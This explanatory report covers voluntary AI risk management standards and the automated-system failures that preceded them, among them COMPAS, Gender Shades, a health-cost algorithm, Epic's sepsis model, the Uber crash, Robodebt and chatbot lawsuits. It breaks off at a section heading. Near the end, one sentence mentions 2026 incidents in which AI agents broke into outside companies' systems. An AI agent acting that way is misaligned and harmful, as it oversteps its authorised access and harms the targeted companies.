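# Voluntary AI Risk Management Standards: Why They Emerged and What They Contain

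## What is a voluntary AI risk management standard?

A voluntary AI risk management standard is a published set of practices for finding, measuring and reducing the harm an AI system may cause, and no law obliges an organisation to follow it. "Standard" here covers government frameworks, the numbered documents of international standards bodies, codes of conduct and the public promises of AI companies. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) notes that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, tracks well over a thousand national and international AI initiatives, and that the overwhelming majority are non-binding.

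A company that receives 10,000 job applications a year might plan to buy a tool that scores CVs, so that its recruiters read only the top-scoring fifth. Anti-discrimination law applies whether or not the company follows a voluntary standard. If it follows one, it also writes down what the tool is for and whom its scores affect, works out how the scores could go wrong, and decides in advance how much error it will accept. It tests the tool, adds safeguards, makes a named person accountable for the results and keeps checking them after launch. If the risk remains unacceptable, it does not use the tool. The best-known of these documents, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says explicitly that where severe harm is occurring or imminent, development and deployment should stop safely until the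 organisation can manage the risk.

The software firm that built the CV tool is its developer, and the company that uses it on applicants is its deployer. The developer often does not know how customers will use the system, and the deployer may not realise that its own use carries risks the developer never considered. The applicants are neither developers nor deployers, and they never use the tool themselves. NIST stresses that the people a system may harm are not always its users.

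The NIST framework defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims, and residual risk is what remains after safeguards are in place. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance. Laws and industry norms may narrow the choice, but where they set no limit, the organisation sets its own, so two employers can follow the same framework and accept very different error rates.

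Standards bodies do not fully agree on what risk is. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, defines it in terms of the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) draws this contrast and prefers the safety definition for the most capable general-purpose systems. Neither definition fits the CV tool well. A hiring company's objectives are to fill posts and avoid lawsuits, and rejecting a good applicant has almost no effect on those objectives if nobody notices. Guide 51 focuses on harm to people, but mainly to their lives and physical safety, which a lost interview does not threaten. NIST's broader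 definition of harm suits this case best because it also covers civil liberties and damage to groups and communities.

### The risk management cycle

ISO published ISO 31000 in 2009 and revised it in 2018. The standard applies to any organisation and any kind of risk, and most AI standards follow its sequence of steps. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO 31000 to AI.

The cycle starts with context, when the company defines the scope (which jobs, which countries, whether a recruiter can overrule a score) and the criteria for judging later whether a risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues describe this step in the NIST framework as specifying the system's purpose, requirements and stakeholders, and the relevant features of its setting. The criteria should be set before testing because a company that has already seen its results can choose a limit to suit them.

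The organization next identifies the sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the controls already in place and the consequences. For the CV tool, one source is training data drawn from past hiring. The event might be that the tool marks down gaps in employment, and the consequence might be that people who took time off to care for children lose interviews. The existing control might be a recruiter who reads a random sample of rejected CVs. The organization then analyses the risks by estimating how likely each event is and how bad it would be. Finally, it evaluates them by comparing those estimates with the criteria from the first step and deciding whether to accept each risk or do something about it.

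Responding to a risk is called treatment, and ISO 31000 lists seven options. The company can avoid the risk by not buying the tool. It can also remove the source, make the event less likely, reduce the consequences, share the risk through a contract or insurance, or knowingly accept the risk. It can also take on more risk to pursue an opportunity. Some of these options protect only the company. An indemnity from the software vendor would cover the employer's legal bill but do nothing for rejected applicants, which is why Ziosi and colleagues use the term "mitigation" instead and leave out transfer and acceptance.

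The last step is monitoring. When the mix of applicants changes or the vendor updates its model, the company repeats the process from the first step, using the new evidence. At every step, it consults the people affected and keeps records.

All of this assumes that someone can state what the system is for, which is easy for a CV scorer but much harder for a general-purpose chatbot. The same recruiter could ask the chatbot to rank the same CVs, but its developer released it for thousands of other uses too. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk management standards predate such systems and address narrow ones.

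### Likelihood times consequence

This example uses invented numbers to show how analysis, treatment and tolerance fit together. Suppose the company finds two possible faults in the CV tool. A file-format bug has a 50% chance of occurring in a given year and would wrongly reject 20 qualified applicants. A hidden penalty for career breaks has a 5% chance of being present but would wrongly reject 1,000.

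- File-format bug: 0.50 × 20 = 10 expected wrongful rejections a year.
- Career-break penalty: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 expected wrongful rejections a year.

The less likely fault carries five times the risk. The company now tests the tool on pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break, which cuts the chance of the penalty going undetected to 1%. The residual risk is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, the same as for the other fault. Both are within the company's tolerance of 15 per fault, so it goes ahead. But the penalty could turn away a thousand people at once, many of them probably women, while the other fault turns away a handful in most bad years. A careful company would therefore also cap the worst-case harm.

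The possible consequences of using an AI system can also matter more than its technical sophistication. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, tells its examiners that a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

In practice the company would know neither the 5% nor the 1,000. It never learns how the people it rejected would have done the job. The vendor may have tested the tool on a different population or with a different measure, or may not disclose its method. NIST lists these obstacles and several more. Experts do not agree on robust ways to measure AI risk, and existing metrics can be gamed or can miss differences between groups. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. To judge the tool fairly, the company would also need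 to know how often recruiters turned away good people before the tool arrived. NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high or low. Many organisations instead use ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high", which are also judgements but involve less calculation.

### What the documents bind an organisation to

Voluntary standards differ considerably in what they require of an organisation that adopts them, and principles require the least. Governments adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019 as part of a formal Recommendation, which has no legal force. The principles name five values: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. A company that uses software to score CVs could endorse all five without learning how to test that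 software. The Recommendation's more practical contribution is vocabulary, since NIST adapted its own definition of an AI system from it.

A framework turns values into tasks. The NIST AI RMF groups these tasks into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation decide how much to do. Organisations do not sign it, and nobody certifies that they follow it. A company that says it "follows NIST" may have worked through the whole document or only a few pages.

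ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is stricter because it contains requirements that an auditor can check. It is a management system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs its processes. To be certified, a company has to pass an audit by an outside body, typically every three years with annual visits in between.

In a public commitment, named companies promise specific actions, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and outsiders can compare what the companies promised with what they do. The signatories so far have mostly been developers of the most capable models, so the company with the CV tool would at most be their customer.

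A claim of compliance can concern an organisation's processes or a system's performance. Dhiman stresses that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and not any particular system, and the NIST framework is also mostly about process. Two employers certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore use CV-screening tools with quite different error rates. A performance standard would set a test and a pass mark, such as a maximum gap between the rates at which the tool wrongly rejects men and women. ISO and IEC have published methods for measuring how well a classifier performs, but these methods don't specify what score is good enough.

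The standards also differ in who vouches for an organisation's claim to follow them. Under the NIST framework, the organisation vouches for itself. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it can hire an accredited auditor, whose certificate is better evidence than the organisation's own word, but only about its process. ISO did not intend ISO 31000 for certification. The "ISO 31000 certified" professionals whom training firms advertise hold a personal credential, which does not prove how their employers behave.

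### Who writes them, and in what order they appeared

NIST belongs to the US Department of Commerce and has no power to regulate AI companies. Congress directed it to write the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST developed the framework through a public request for information, three workshops, and comments on a concept paper and two drafts. According to a notice above NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the online version of the framework's opening chapter, a revision is in progress.

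The international standards come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies, 39 participating and 25 observing, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the IEEE have liaison status. The IEEE, the engineers' professional association, also publishes its own standards. Governments jointly write principles and codes through the OECD and the G7, and AI companies draft their own safety policies.

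The main voluntary documents appeared in this order:

- May 2019: OECD governments adopt the Recommendation on AI, with its five principles.
- September 2021: the IEEE publishes IEEE 7000, a process for handling ethical concerns during system design.
- 26 January 2023: NIST releases the AI RMF 1.0.
- February 2023: ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 23894, their guidance on AI risk management.
- July 2023: seven US companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
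- October 2023: the G7 issues the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- December 2023: ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001.
- May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- 26 July 2024: NIST adds a profile for generative AI, with twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions.
- July 2025: the European Commission publishes a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models.
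- 29 September 2026: US technology companies sign an accord on "super intelligence".

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is binding law, but the US federal government has kept to a voluntary approach. When the White House presented the 2026 accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

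US federal documents since that day use "super intelligence" or "SI". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that President Trump ordered agencies to use these terms in place of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents, to refer to the same technologies. Statutes, existing regulations and contracts keep the old term. Both terms now appear in NIST's materials. Its retitled topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name, while a report NIST announced in November 2026 is called *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

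## Which failures of deployed systems prompted the standards?

In the seven years before NIST released its framework in January 2023, journalists, academics, accident investigators and courts documented serious harm from automated systems already in use. Some of these systems had learned from data, while others only followed rules or did simple arithmetic. The causes also differed. Some systems made more mistakes about one group than another, some predicted the wrong thing, some did well in the maker's tests but badly in use, and in two government schemes hardly anyone took responsibility for the results. NIST's early papers cite several of these cases by name. Others are linked to the standards only by having happened earlier.

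### Unequal errors

US courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that the scores inform decisions at every stage of the criminal justice system, including bond amounts. One of the most common is COMPAS, from Northpointe, now called equivant. It rates people from 1 to 10 using criminal records and a questionnaire. The full assessment has 137 items, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says most of them concern a person's needs and don't affect the risk score.

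Broward County in Florida used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained two years of the county's scores through a public records request, matched them to court and jail records, and looked for new offences within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, with any score above 4 treated as "higher risk":

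| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not re-offend, but had a higher-risk score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Re-offended, but had a low-risk score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a higher-risk score and did re-offend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Black defendants who did not re-offend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not re-offend to have been labeled higher risk. The score was also not very accurate overall. About four in ten people labeled higher risk did not re-offend, and the predictions of violent crime were right only 20% of the time.

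Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, arguing in equivant's *Response to ProPublica* that the journalists ignored the groups' different re-offending rates, which were 51% and 39% in these counts. The company asked whether a higher-risk label meant the same thing for both groups, and the last row of the table suggests that it roughly did. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp reanalysed the data and found no predictive bias by race, according to CJI, the criminal justice institute where Bechtel worked. ProPublica accepted the last row but replied that the mistakes still fell unequally. Both sides had counted correctly. When two groups re-offend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot equalise all three rows, and the standards' definitions of fairness have to deal with this conflict.

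The data also have flaws. ProPublica checked a sample of 400 cases and found that it had attached the wrong criminal record to nearly 4%. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that the two-year files contain too many re-offenders. That inflates the last row of the table but not the first, which counts only people who did not re-offend.

A deeper problem is that both sides measured crime by arrests and charges, but police do not catch every offender or watch every neighbourhood equally closely. NIST's guidance on AI bias, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of developers using arrests and convictions to stand in for "criminality", which nobody can measure directly.

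Defendants could not investigate any of this. Northpointe told ProPublica which kinds of factors went into the score, such as education and employment, but kept the calculation secret, calling it proprietary, so outsiders cannot say with confidence whether COMPAS uses machine learning or a simpler weighted sum.

Joy Buolamwini discovered unequal errors in face analysis by accident while she was a graduate student at MIT, working on an art installation that followed people's head movements. MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* reports that the commercial software did not track darker-skinned users reliably, so a lighter-skinned team member had to demonstrate the installation. She then tried photographs of herself on several commercial programs. Some found no face, and the others repeatedly got her gender wrong.

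Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, turned this experience into a controlled test. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type. The researchers then had software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ label every face as male or female. The error rates, in per cent, were:

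| Developer | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%, and a company could have quoted that figure as proof that its product was ready to sell.

The likely cause is training data with too few darker-skinned women, but this is partly inference, because none of the three companies disclosed what it had trained on. Two public test sets of the time were 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so a developer who relied on them might never have noticed the problem. *Gender Shades* found the same pattern in the South African portraits alone, which were about as sharp as the European ones and covered the widest range of skin types. This suggests that worse photographs from the African parliaments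 do not explain the errors. Skin colour may still not be the direct cause, because facial shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training data could produce the same errors.

IBM replied that it had already spent eight or nine months on a new model, trained on half a million more balanced images. By June 2018 it said it had cut its error rate nearly tenfold, according to The Mercury News' *Less biased facial recognition?* (2018). A repeat of the outside test that August was less favorable, with the gap in error rates between IBM's best-served and worst-served groups halved from 34 percentage points to 17. Microsoft had cut its gap from 21 points to under 2, and Face++ from 34 to under 4. Amazon, which the original study had left out, misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women. Public embarrassment seems to have prompted improvement mainly at the companies the researchers had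 named. IBM gave up face recognition in 2020, amid protests over police racism, and Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) traces that decision in part to Buolamwini and Gebru's research.

Guessing whether a face is male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is. Face recognition software compares two photographs, scores their similarity and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) of NIST complained that critics kept citing the gender studies against recognition systems that those studies had never tested. The three researchers tested 189 recognition algorithms, most of them commercial, on 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people.

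They found that rates of false positives, where the software matches two different people, differed between groups much more than rates of false negatives, where it fails to match two pictures of the same person. False positive rates often varied by a factor of ten to more than a hundred, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three. On high-quality immigration photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which again suggests that training data is a cause. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that African American women had higher rates of false positives in searches of an FBI mugshot database.

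The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses instead that six suppliers had search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives. HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology* reports that US Customs and Border Protection also defended its use of the technology and the steps it takes to make it reliable. The association is right about the best products, but an agency normally runs one algorithm, which may not be among them. Grother and colleagues hold each owner responsible for knowing how its own algorithm performs, preferably by testing it on its own images.

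A false face recognition match can put someone in jail. In early 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, ran the photograph on a shoplifting suspect's fake driving licence through face recognition software. It matched the photograph to Nijeer Parks, who had been about 30 miles away at the time. Parks spent ten days in jail and paid roughly $5,000 for his defence before the case was dismissed for lack of evidence, as Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in 2020. He was the third American known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a false face recognition match. All three were Black men, though three cases are far too few to measure a rate.

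Better software would not remove this danger entirely. Investigators often set the threshold to zero, so the program returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, even when the culprit is not in the database. An officer then picks from the list, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that many people are bad at this.

### A wrong target

US hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so they use software to identify who should get them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined one commercial tool at a large teaching hospital, comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. They estimated that tools of this type covered some 200 million Americans a year. The tool they studied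 did not use race as an input.

The problem began when the developer trained the model to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, although the programme was for patients who would need the most care. The developer chose cost because insurers record every payment, whereas need is difficult to measure from a database.

Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and his colleagues attributed the gap to poorer access to care and, probably, less trust in doctors. The model learned this pattern and correctly predicted lower costs for Black patients, which gave them lower risk scores. Because the hospital automatically put forward only patients in the top 3% of scores, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white one to be put forward. At the cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions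 than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that giving equally sick patients an equal chance would have raised the Black share of those automatically put forward from 18% to 47%.

The model already predicted costs well, so more data would not have helped. Schwartz and colleagues use the example in their NIST guidance, where they warn that AI technologies "can be perfectly accurate and still contribute to harmful outcomes". An employer could make the same mistake by testing a CV-scoring tool on how well it predicts whom past managers promoted. Even a perfect score would be little evidence that the tool can identify who would do the job well.

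Obermeyer's team then trained new models on the same data to predict different targets, one total cost and another the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 27% under the chronic-conditions model. The developer also repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

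Press reports identified the seller as UnitedHealth's Optum, which said predicted cost was only one of several things providers should consider when choosing patients. That is a fair point about patients whom doctors reviewed individually, but it is less convincing for those the hospital put forward automatically on the score alone.

### Failure outside the test setting

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a supplier of patient-record software, offered a model that monitors patients for sepsis and alerts staff. Hundreds of US hospitals used it, although there was little independent evidence that it worked. It was a fairly simple regression model that Epic had fitted to records from three health systems.

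*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. The model scored 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, while Epic had told customers to expect between 0.76 and 0.83.

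Timing may explain much of the gap. The researchers had counted only the scores that the model gave before sepsis set in. When they also counted scores from the first three hours afterwards, the result rose to 0.80, close to Epic's figure. By then doctors may already have ordered tests and antibiotics, and a model that responds to those orders can score well without giving doctors new information.

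Epic objected that the study had skipped the tuning each hospital must do before using the model. In 2022 the company released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. By raising that objection, Epic partly conceded the point, because if a model needs local tuning, a hospital cannot rely on the developer's test results from elsewhere.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in its 2019 report. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and changed the classification several times. Each time, it discarded its record of where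 she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

The software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a crash was coming. It waited one second before acting, because Uber had added a delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but she was watching a video on her phone. Machine learning handled object recognition, but the discarded history and the one-second delay were ordinary design choices, which an engineer could have found by asking what would happen if someone crossed in the wrong place.

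The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against operators getting bored while monitoring a system that usually works. The test unit had no safety plan and no manager dedicated to safety. Uber suspended its road tests, then put a second person in each car, removed the delay and began setting up a formal safety management system.

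The investigators also examined the voluntary scheme meant to cover such tests and found it inadequate, which makes this inquiry the one most directly relevant to voluntary standards. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, invited companies to publish safety self-assessments but did not require them to. Many companies testing on public roads had not published one, the published reports varied widely in detail, and NHTSA did not evaluate them. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the reports compulsory and assess them.

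### No one answerable

Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, used no machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax office records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she correctly claimed benefits. The scheme averaged her yearly income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while she was out of work. The government then sent people in her position debt notices and left them to prove the debts wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Before the scheme, staff had checked such mismatches by hand and asked employers for records.

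Between 2015 and 2019 the government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of that amount. Recipients complained from the start, and tribunals repeatedly ruled against income averaging. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaged income could not prove a debt. It later repaid the money and agreed to compensation, including a further A$475 million in 2025. The royal commission found in 2023 that a department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law. Officials then left the legal problem out of the proposal to cabinet. Someone with the authority to stop the scheme needed to read the legal advice and act on it, because no bias test or accuracy score would have fixed the failure.

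The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved a machine learning system, though the system caused only part of the damage. The tax authority used a model to flag applications that might contain errors or fraud. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Applications with high scores went to an official, who was not told what had raised the score.

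People and ordinary rules caused the harm that followed, so the algorithm is a poor explanation for the affair. The tax authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, and the courts upheld this harsh reading for years. A parent who could not document a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials also wrongly labelled parents as fraudsters and refused them payment plans. More than 20,000 families suffered, and many lost homes or jobs. Parents, a lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament spent years exposing the facts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 and promised victims at least €30,000 each. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful use of nationality data.

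### Chatbots

A chatbot can harm its user even when no one has made a decision about that person. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more US states followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies, Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026.

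These are allegations, and they are harder to test than the cases above. An auditor can count how often a program mislabels faces, but has no similar way to determine how a long private conversation affected someone who was already unwell, or what that person would have done without it. A claim about how OpenAI advertised the product may be easier to prove, since it depends mostly on what the company knew and told the public.

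### Did the failures cause the standards?

Published documents link failures in face analysis to NIST's work. Grother and colleagues list studies of gender-labelling software among the reasons for NIST's 2019 test. Two years later, NIST published a draft on bias, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, as one of a series of papers leading up to its risk framework. In it, Schwartz, Down and colleagues (2021) use Gender Shades as their main example of what goes wrong before anyone writes code, when a team chooses its data and decides what counts as a valid face. They add that outside researchers found the problem and the teams that built the systems did not.

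The draft drew on a review of 313 articles, books and reports. Its references include ProPublica's COMPAS investigation, Obermeyer's study, a news report that New York regulators were looking into UnitedHealth's algorithm, NIST's own face recognition test and the article about Parks's arrest. They also include a Reuters story about a real counterpart of the CV tool, a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped because it was biased against women. The draft's example for the design stage is a less famous failure, an admissions program at the University of Texas that was meant to find good doctoral students but learned to copy earlier admissions officers.

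The 2022 final version repeats that there is "no shortage of examples" of harm in hiring, health care and criminal justice. These cases also shaped its advice. Schwartz and colleagues tell developers to show that a system measures what it is supposed to measure, which is the lesson of the health-care algorithm. They want organisations to retest a system in the setting where they use it and to keep monitoring it after launch. They also argue that balanced data alone cannot solve the problem, because people and institutions have their own biases.

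NIST would have produced a document of some kind even if no one had examined COMPAS. Its work on AI standards goes back to a presidential order of February 2019 on maintaining American leadership in AI. In its plan responding to that order, NIST wrote of speeding up the development of reliable and trustworthy AI. Congress then ordered the risk framework in 2020. The failures probably had more influence on what the framework covers and on the attention it gives to people harmed by systems they never use.

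The link between other failures and the standards is weaker. The 2021 draft cites no NTSB report on the Uber crash, though one would not expect a paper about bias to cite one. Wong's sepsis study came out in the same month as the draft, too late to shape it. Robodebt and the Dutch affair were public knowledge before NIST finished its framework, but that timing is not evidence that they influenced it. The international committee behind ISO/IEC 42001 held its first meeting in April 2018, two months after Gender Shades appeared and one month after the Uber crash. Neither can have led to the committee's creation, though both may have affected its later work. OECD governments adopted their AI principles five months before Obermeyer's study came out.

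The chatbot suits came too late to prompt any of the main NIST or ISO/IEC documents. NIST published its generative AI profile almost two years before Florida sued. The suits and the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems can influence only the revisions.

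## Why choose voluntary standards instead of law?

Governments could have responded to these failures with binding rules, as the European Union later did. The US Congress instead asked for a voluntary framework, and some companies wrote their own standards. Officials and executives have publicly given reasons for these choices. Scholars have inferred other reasons that neither group has much incentive to admit, mainly by working out who benefits when a law does not pass.

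### What Congress ordered

Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as part of the 2021 defence bill. The bill became law on 1 January 2021 over a presidential veto, according to *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley. The section on NIST, now part of the U.S. Code, gave the agency two years to work with public and private organisations on a "voluntary risk management framework". NIST released version 1.0 about three and a half weeks after that deadline.

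Congress also specified much of the content. It wanted methods for building and assessing trustworthy AI and reducing its risks, along with case studies and common definitions of properties such as safety, privacy, fairness and bias. NIST had to draw on existing voluntary standards and industry practice, and could not require anyone to use particular technology products. The section does not let NIST inspect a company, demand its records or fine it. Congress authorised $64 million for this and NIST's other AI work in 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, although an authorisation is only permission to spend.

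So NIST never had to choose between a voluntary framework and a binding one. The section doesn't explain why Congress wanted the framework to be voluntary, so the reasons below come from earlier practice and from what officials have said since.

### Governments' reasons

NIST had written a voluntary framework before. After a bill on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, failed in the Senate in 2012, President Obama ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework, which it published in February 2014. The Cybersecurity Framework sorted security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and split each into categories and subcategories. NIST reused this layout for AI, with four functions. Two years after publication, 70% of organisations in one survey regarded the Cybersecurity Framework as best practice, though some found it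 expensive to put in place. This doesn't show that the framework reduced break-ins, but its good reputation gave Congress grounds to expect that companies would use a NIST document voluntarily.

A second reason is speed. Legislators can take years to pass a law, and a law that names particular techniques may be out of date when it takes effect. NIST calls its AI framework a "living document" and promises to review it regularly, but its record so far is mixed. NIST published the framework two months after ChatGPT came out, then took another year and a half to publish a profile for generative AI. The revision that the White House ordered in July 2025 was still unfinished well into 2026. Speed is also a stronger argument against detailed statutes than against binding law in general, because legislators can impose a broad duty and let a regulator update the details.

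Expertise is also scarce. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, says technical skill is concentrated in NIST, especially in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Developers have signed voluntary agreements that let CAISI examine models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. A regulator with few specialists would depend heavily on the companies it regulated, since they have the models and most of the test results. But Congress could pay for more specialists, so this is a better argument for delaying regulation than for rejecting it.

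US officials now defend voluntary standards most often on the grounds that they protect innovation. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". President Trump repeated the argument in a June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and credited America's lead partly to its refusal to overregulate. He gave no estimate of what regulation would cost. The Action Plan also implies a less familiar argument, that good standards help companies sell AI. Its section on adoption attributes the slow uptake of AI in fields such as health care partly to distrust and a lack of clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks.

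### How NIST drafted the framework

NIST began in July 2021 with a request for information, a public notice asking what the framework should cover. It held a workshop in October and published a concept paper in December. In March 2022 it released the first full draft and held a second workshop. It released the second draft in August and held the last workshop in October. NIST posted the public comments online, so anyone can see who asked for what.

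On its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, NIST describes the process of developing the framework as consensus-driven, open and transparent. Congress had required collaboration, but NIST also had practical reasons for it. NIST could not require anyone to use the framework, so it needed future users to find it workable. It also needed them to explain how their systems fail, and companies may talk more freely to an agency that cannot fine them.

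Developing standards by consensus can favour companies over the people their systems affect. A demand that most companies would reject is unlikely to remain after two rounds of comments, and a software firm can send staff to a workshop more easily than a rejected job applicant can take a day off to attend. NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, as one would expect from such a process. That decision may also be sensible, because the error rate that people can accept in a film recommender would be intolerable in a sepsis alarm.

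### What companies gain

The least controversial benefit of voluntary standards is a shared vocabulary, which the OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls a "common language". An employer choosing between CV-scoring tools can ask every vendor the same questions about bias and compare the answers. Without shared definitions, each vendor can define bias in whatever way makes its product look best.

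Customers can make following a voluntary standard a condition of sale. If a hospital buys only from vendors that hold a certificate or have completed an assessment, a vendor that wants the contract must do the same, even though no law requires it. Some companies also adopt standards in the hope of protection in court. A company accused of negligence can use its compliance records to argue that it took reasonable care, and a few US states strengthen this defence with safe harbours. The same records can hurt the company if they show that it knew about a fault and did nothing.

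Companies in the same industry also share a reputation. Buyers and voters often cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, so a disaster at one firm can drive customers away from all the others too. Chemical makers had this problem after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and they responded with a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care.

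Environmental economists have studied voluntary programmes for much longer than anyone has studied AI standards. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon considers the possibility that pollution is a sign of waste, so a company that cleans up also saves money. An employer that tests its CV-screening tool might likewise lose fewer good applicants. But Lyon thought industry's sudden turn to voluntary environmental protection looked "strange, if not downright suspicious", and he had already helped develop a less flattering explanation.

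### Pre-empting a law

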